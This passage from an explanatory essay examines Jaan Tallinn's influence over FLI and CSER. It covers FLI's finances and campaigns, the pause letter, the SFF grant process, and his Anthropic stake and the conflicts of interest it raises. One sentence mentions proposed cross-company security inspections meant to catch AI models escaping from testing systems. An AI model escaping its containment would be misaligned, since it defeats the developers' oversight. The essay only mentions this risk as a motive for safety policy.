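The tax figure for spending in 2015 is lower than the $2.9 million in FLI's annual report, probably because a separate community foundation managed the fund that paid for the grants. The 2021 figure overstates what FLI could spend, because FLI lost about $124 million selling assets that year and another $90 million in 2022. Most of the 2022 spending was grants to other charities, which the Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* lists as $372.7 million.

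Buterin's gift probably still pays indirectly for much of FLI's work. FLI says the gift serves partly as an endowment. It also says that it raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and covered the rest of its spending from the endowment, yet its tax filing for that year records $21.1 million in contributions. Most likely, a related organisation holds the endowment and passes money on as grants. In 2025 FLI received $45.2 million, 99 per cent of its revenue, from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. The accounts do not show where Lightcone's money came from.

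FLI's emphasis on AI seems to be its own choice rather than its donors'. Musk had given money for AI research, but FLI could have spent Buterin's gift on any risk. It began with a $25 million grant programme for existential risks in general, but its largest campaigns since then have been about AI.

FLI remains a large grant-maker, and grants to other charities made up 58 per cent of its spending in 2025. It also spent $5.8 million, about an eighth of the total, on marketing and communications that year. In 2015, outreach made up 3 per cent of its spending.

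### The pause letter

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way others could verify, and to use the time to develop shared safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. FLI had moved from asking for research alongside AI development to asking for a pause in the most advanced development.

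Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. No leading company paused. Musk had said that developers would not heed the warning, "but at least it was said".

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters. She called ignoring harms that AI was already causing "a privilege that some of us don't have". Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

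His reply has some support in the letter, which mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, said he had signed because of dangers such as propaganda. In October 2023 FLI also joined the youth group Encode Justice in proposing US policies on both present and future harms. But the letter's main demand better supports Mitchell's complaint about priorities, because a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have done nothing about the systems people were already using.

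Tallinn signed the letter. FLI's history does not record who proposed or drafted it, so his signature and his seat on the board are evidence only that he supported it.

### AI work since 2024

Of the 40 people now on FLI's staff page, 22 are on the policy team, including specialists in the European Union, the United Nations, military AI and individual US states. FLI pressed for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, and in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) takes some credit for shaping the law. It also began an AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices, and published the latest edition in the summer of 2026.

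In October 2025 FLI published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support. FLI counted more than 65,000 signatures that month. Unlike the six-month pause, the ban would have no fixed end. The ban is close to what Tallinn now wants, though he has called for a moratorium on further training of AI models in general.

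FLI has since built a broader political coalition. In January 2026 it brought technologists, policymakers and religious leaders together in New Orleans. *Keep The Future Human* (2026), FLI's preamble to the meeting, warned that companies were racing to replace people as carers, as companions and in most jobs. A *Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed in March, with support from the American Federation of Teachers, the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon. By September more than a million people had signed it. FLI then held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington.

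This differs considerably from how Tallinn prefers to argue. He has said that people who fear extinction should say so, while much of the new campaign is about childhood, work and faith. But the declaration also includes a demand for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, so FLI has not hidden its older concern about extinction.

FLI now often addresses other risks through their connection to AI. In May 2026 it finished an 18-month project with the Federation of American Scientists on how AI affects dangers such as biological and computer attacks. In announcing the result, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) called FLI "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank".

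Tallinn's clearest individual contribution to FLI's recent public work was his opening keynote at a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024. FLI's accounts of its later campaigns mostly feature Tegmark, Aguirre and the staff. As a director, Tallinn shares responsibility for those campaigns, but FLI does not publish how individual directors vote.

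## How much influence does Tallinn have, and do his AI investments conflict with his roles?

Tallinn has had little formal power over CSER but has considerably more over FLI. As an adviser to CSER he could offer opinions, but the University of Cambridge employs the staff and controls the budget, and CSER's director could ignore him. At FLI he holds one of five votes on the board, so he needs two other directors to carry a decision. The other four directors are his fellow founders, so the board has no outsider to question the founders' judgement.

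He has also sat on expert groups that advised the European Commission and the United Nations on AI, though these groups could only make recommendations. He has served on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit.

Tallinn can attract public attention without holding an official post. When he spoke to the BBC in December 2026, news outlets in several countries repeated his warning within a day or so. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) introduced him as a co-founder of both Skype and CSER, so the centre he helped to make respectable now adds to his own standing. Kahn thought in 2020 that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat from AI than any other technology investor, though he was much less well known than Musk.

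### How the SFF distributes his money

His money probably gives him more influence over the field than any of his roles. Tallinn reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* that his donations funded $51 million in grants that year, about three times FLI's total spending. He makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly collects and assesses applications, then recommends grants for donors to pay. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn.

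The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Twelve assessors took part in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For each applicant, an assessor estimates how much good another dollar would do at each size of grant. An assessor might value a small group's first $100,000 highly and its next $100,000 much less. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he would value letting each assessor direct more of his money. Software combines the two sets of estimates, and everyone can revise them as discussion goes on.

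The assessors therefore make most of the detailed choices, but Tallinn has a leading part in picking them, decides how far to trust each one, and can adjust the final amounts. The SFF says that its funders' priorities guide the assessors, but that the assessors may depart from them.

Tallinn can also bypass the process. In one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recorded a "unilateral grant from Jaan Tallinn to MIT" beyond what the assessors had recommended. The only grant to MIT on the fund's list is $223,000 for Tegmark's research group in 2023, so this was probably it. At other times he has given up nearly all control. The computer scientist Aaronson (2022), in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, announced that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit.

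The 2025 assessors included Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run CSER. Tallinn had brought in people with different priorities, but they did not recommend equal shares of the money. Three assessors whom the SFF had asked to consider fairness recommended $1.8 million of the $34.3 million total, less than the SFF had expected. Another three, asked to consider freedom, recommended about $14 million.

### What CSER and FLI received

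The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists every grant it has recommended since 2019. These are the grants it lists for CSER and FLI themselves:

| Round | CSER | FLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| 2019, fourth quarter | $50,000 | none |
| 2020, first half | none | $140,000 |
| 2020, second half | none | $370,000 |
| 2021, first half | $145,000 | none |
| Total | $235,000 | $640,000 |

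Part of this came directly from Tallinn and part from the SFF's own account, which his donations had initially funded. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb supplied $10,000 of FLI's total. The SFF also recommended $57,000 for a collaboration between CSER and the Berkeley charity in 2020 and 2021, and $280,000 in 2024 for AI: Futures and Responsibility, CSER's joint programme with the Leverhulme centre.

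Tallinn gave at least these amounts. He has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on the SFF's list, and the list starts too late to include his seed funding for either organisation.

FLI depended heavily on this money for a short time. The SFF's recommendations for 2020 came to $510,000, slightly more than FLI's income that year, so FLI presumably received some of the money in 2021. All of the SFF's grants to FLI combined equal about 0.1 per cent of the contributions FLI recorded in 2021, which included Buterin's gift.

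The SFF has recommended nothing for FLI since then. FLI has instead given about $2.5 million to other groups through the SFF in two rounds, roughly four times what it had received. Tallinn's influence at FLI now comes mainly from his seat on the board.

CSER's dependence on Tallinn's money is harder to work out because the centre is part of a university and has no tax return of its own. For comparison, FLI's $1 million grant for a director was more than four times the SFF's direct grants to CSER, and Feinberg gave several million dollars for the professorship. Tallinn's money mattered most at the start, when CSER had almost no other income.

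### His investments in AI companies

Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and was a director of the company before Google bought it in 2014. His stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is much more valuable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, wrote that Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and that his holding was reportedly worth about $18 billion.

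The $18 billion figure is only a rough guide, since Faisal did not explain how it was calculated. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day but closed at $1.27 trillion. At the closing price, an $18 billion holding would be about 1.4 per cent of the company. Even if the estimate is far too high, the stake is worth many times what Tallinn gives away in a year.

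### The case against investing, and his reply

Critics often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if it worries him. One objection is that his money speeds up the technology he fears. Another is that an investor known for worrying about AI makes a company look safer than it is, which helps it recruit staff and win public trust. He might also be reluctant to criticise a company that has made him rich.

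Tallinn has addressed some of these questions in online discussions. He said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would probably have raised as much from venture capital firms, perhaps on better terms. As he understood it, Anthropic's founders did not want such firms' interest in profit to play a large part in their early strategy. He described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

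He also argued that his wealth grows most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work will most need money. The investments therefore work as a kind of insurance against the futures that worry him most.

His claim that others would have replaced his money is plausible. About a year after the first round, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of Anthropic's shares, four times what that round had raised. But his reputation would have been harder to replace. Tallinn thought that having investors who shared the founders' concerns might have helped Anthropic recruit at first, although he was unsure. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also worries about AI, turned down a chance to invest, largely because he did not want to signal approval. Tallinn said that the same consideration had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky around the time he invested.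 He still did not think that refusing would clearly have made the world better.

He has accepted one version of the criticism as fair. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped develop, people should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. One cautious investor may be easy to replace, but if all cautious investors invest because somebody else would, their combined money and approval could make a difference. Tallinn said he was open to improving his policy, but he has not given it up.

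If Anthropic could easily have done without his money, Tallinn probably had little power to change what it did. His defence therefore depends mostly on how he spends the profits. He has said his giving is limited partly by how much of his wealth he can turn into cash. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, he should find it easier to sell. The amount he then gives away will test his policy better than his grants so far.

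### Has the money kept him quiet?

About two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that he objected to companies using AI to build more AI and said, "That process needs to stop." The moratorium he wanted would let companies keep using the models they had.

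He also praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. An investor who cared only about his shares would be unlikely to have welcomed that decision.

The proposal could still be read as helping Anthropic, since a moratorium that left existing models in use would let the company go on selling one of the strongest. Some critics think that large AI companies ask for rules to protect their lead, as Daily Baltic noted in its report of the interview. But a halt to training would probably cost Tallinn far more than it gained him, because investors value Anthropic largely for its expected growth, which depends on better models. Calling for a moratorium cost him little, however, because one interview was unlikely to bring one about.

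His grants are somewhat better evidence. In 2026 the SFF recommended just over $1 million of his money for PauseAI and its German branch, which campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. Since 2023 it has recommended about $7.6 million of his money for the Center for AI Safety and its campaigning arm. In November 2026 the centre organised a public statement against Anthropic. Nearly all of his money was for general support, so the grants do not show that he backed the statement. But he has continued to fund organisations that are free to attack a company he partly owns.

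Tallinn has also offered at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that start inspecting one another's security before releasing new models. The inspectors would look for dangers such as leaks and models escaping from the closed systems where companies test them. The inspections would presumably apply to Anthropic as much as to its rivals.

His conduct makes it unlikely that his shares have kept him silent, but he can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. The conflict is most serious at FLI, where he has a legal duty to put the organisation's interests first. FLI wants governments to ban superintelligence, and it grades Anthropic and other companies in its AI Safety Index. A director with a large holding in one of those companies would normally disclose it and take no part in decisions that might affect its value. Tallinn's investment is well known, but FLI does not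 publish how its directors vote, so outsiders can't tell whether he takes part in those decisions. The conflict matters much less at CSER, because advisers there do not make the decisions.

### Do a few donors control the field?

The broader complaint is that a handful of rich people decide which dangers researchers study. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, argued that a narrow set of moral and technological beliefs had too much influence over existential risk research. They wanted a wider range of people to help decide which risks matter and what to do about them. Cremer also said that senior scholars had privately worried that researchers who criticised leading figures in effective altruism would lose their funding. Their example was Open Philanthropy, not Tallinn.

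Such fears are evidence that researchers depend on donors. A researcher who expects to lose a grant may avoid a subject without being asked to. But showing that a donor directed the work would require evidence that, for example, he blocked a project, changed a conclusion or attached a condition to a grant. The SFF's records contain no such evidence for CSER or FLI. The SFF recommended all its grants to them for general support, so they could decide how to spend the money. CSER also kept its wide agenda although Tallinn cared mainly about AI, and one of its researchers was able to publish a sharp criticism of the field.

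Tallinn can still shape research by choosing whom to support. Donors can move a field towards AI this way without telling anyone what to write. In 2021 the SFF recommended $145,000 of his money for CSER and $1 million for David Krueger's research group, also at Cambridge. In 2024 the joint AI programme received more in one grant than the SFF has ever recommended for CSER itself.

The SFF has tried to make the groups it supports less dependent on one donor. In 2025 it introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays only if a group also raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up about 28 per cent of that year's recommendations. In 2026 the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined him as a donor, and the main grant round grew to $63.6 million. However, Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic's first major funding round, so both donors named in the SFF's 2026 list had invested in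 the same AI company.
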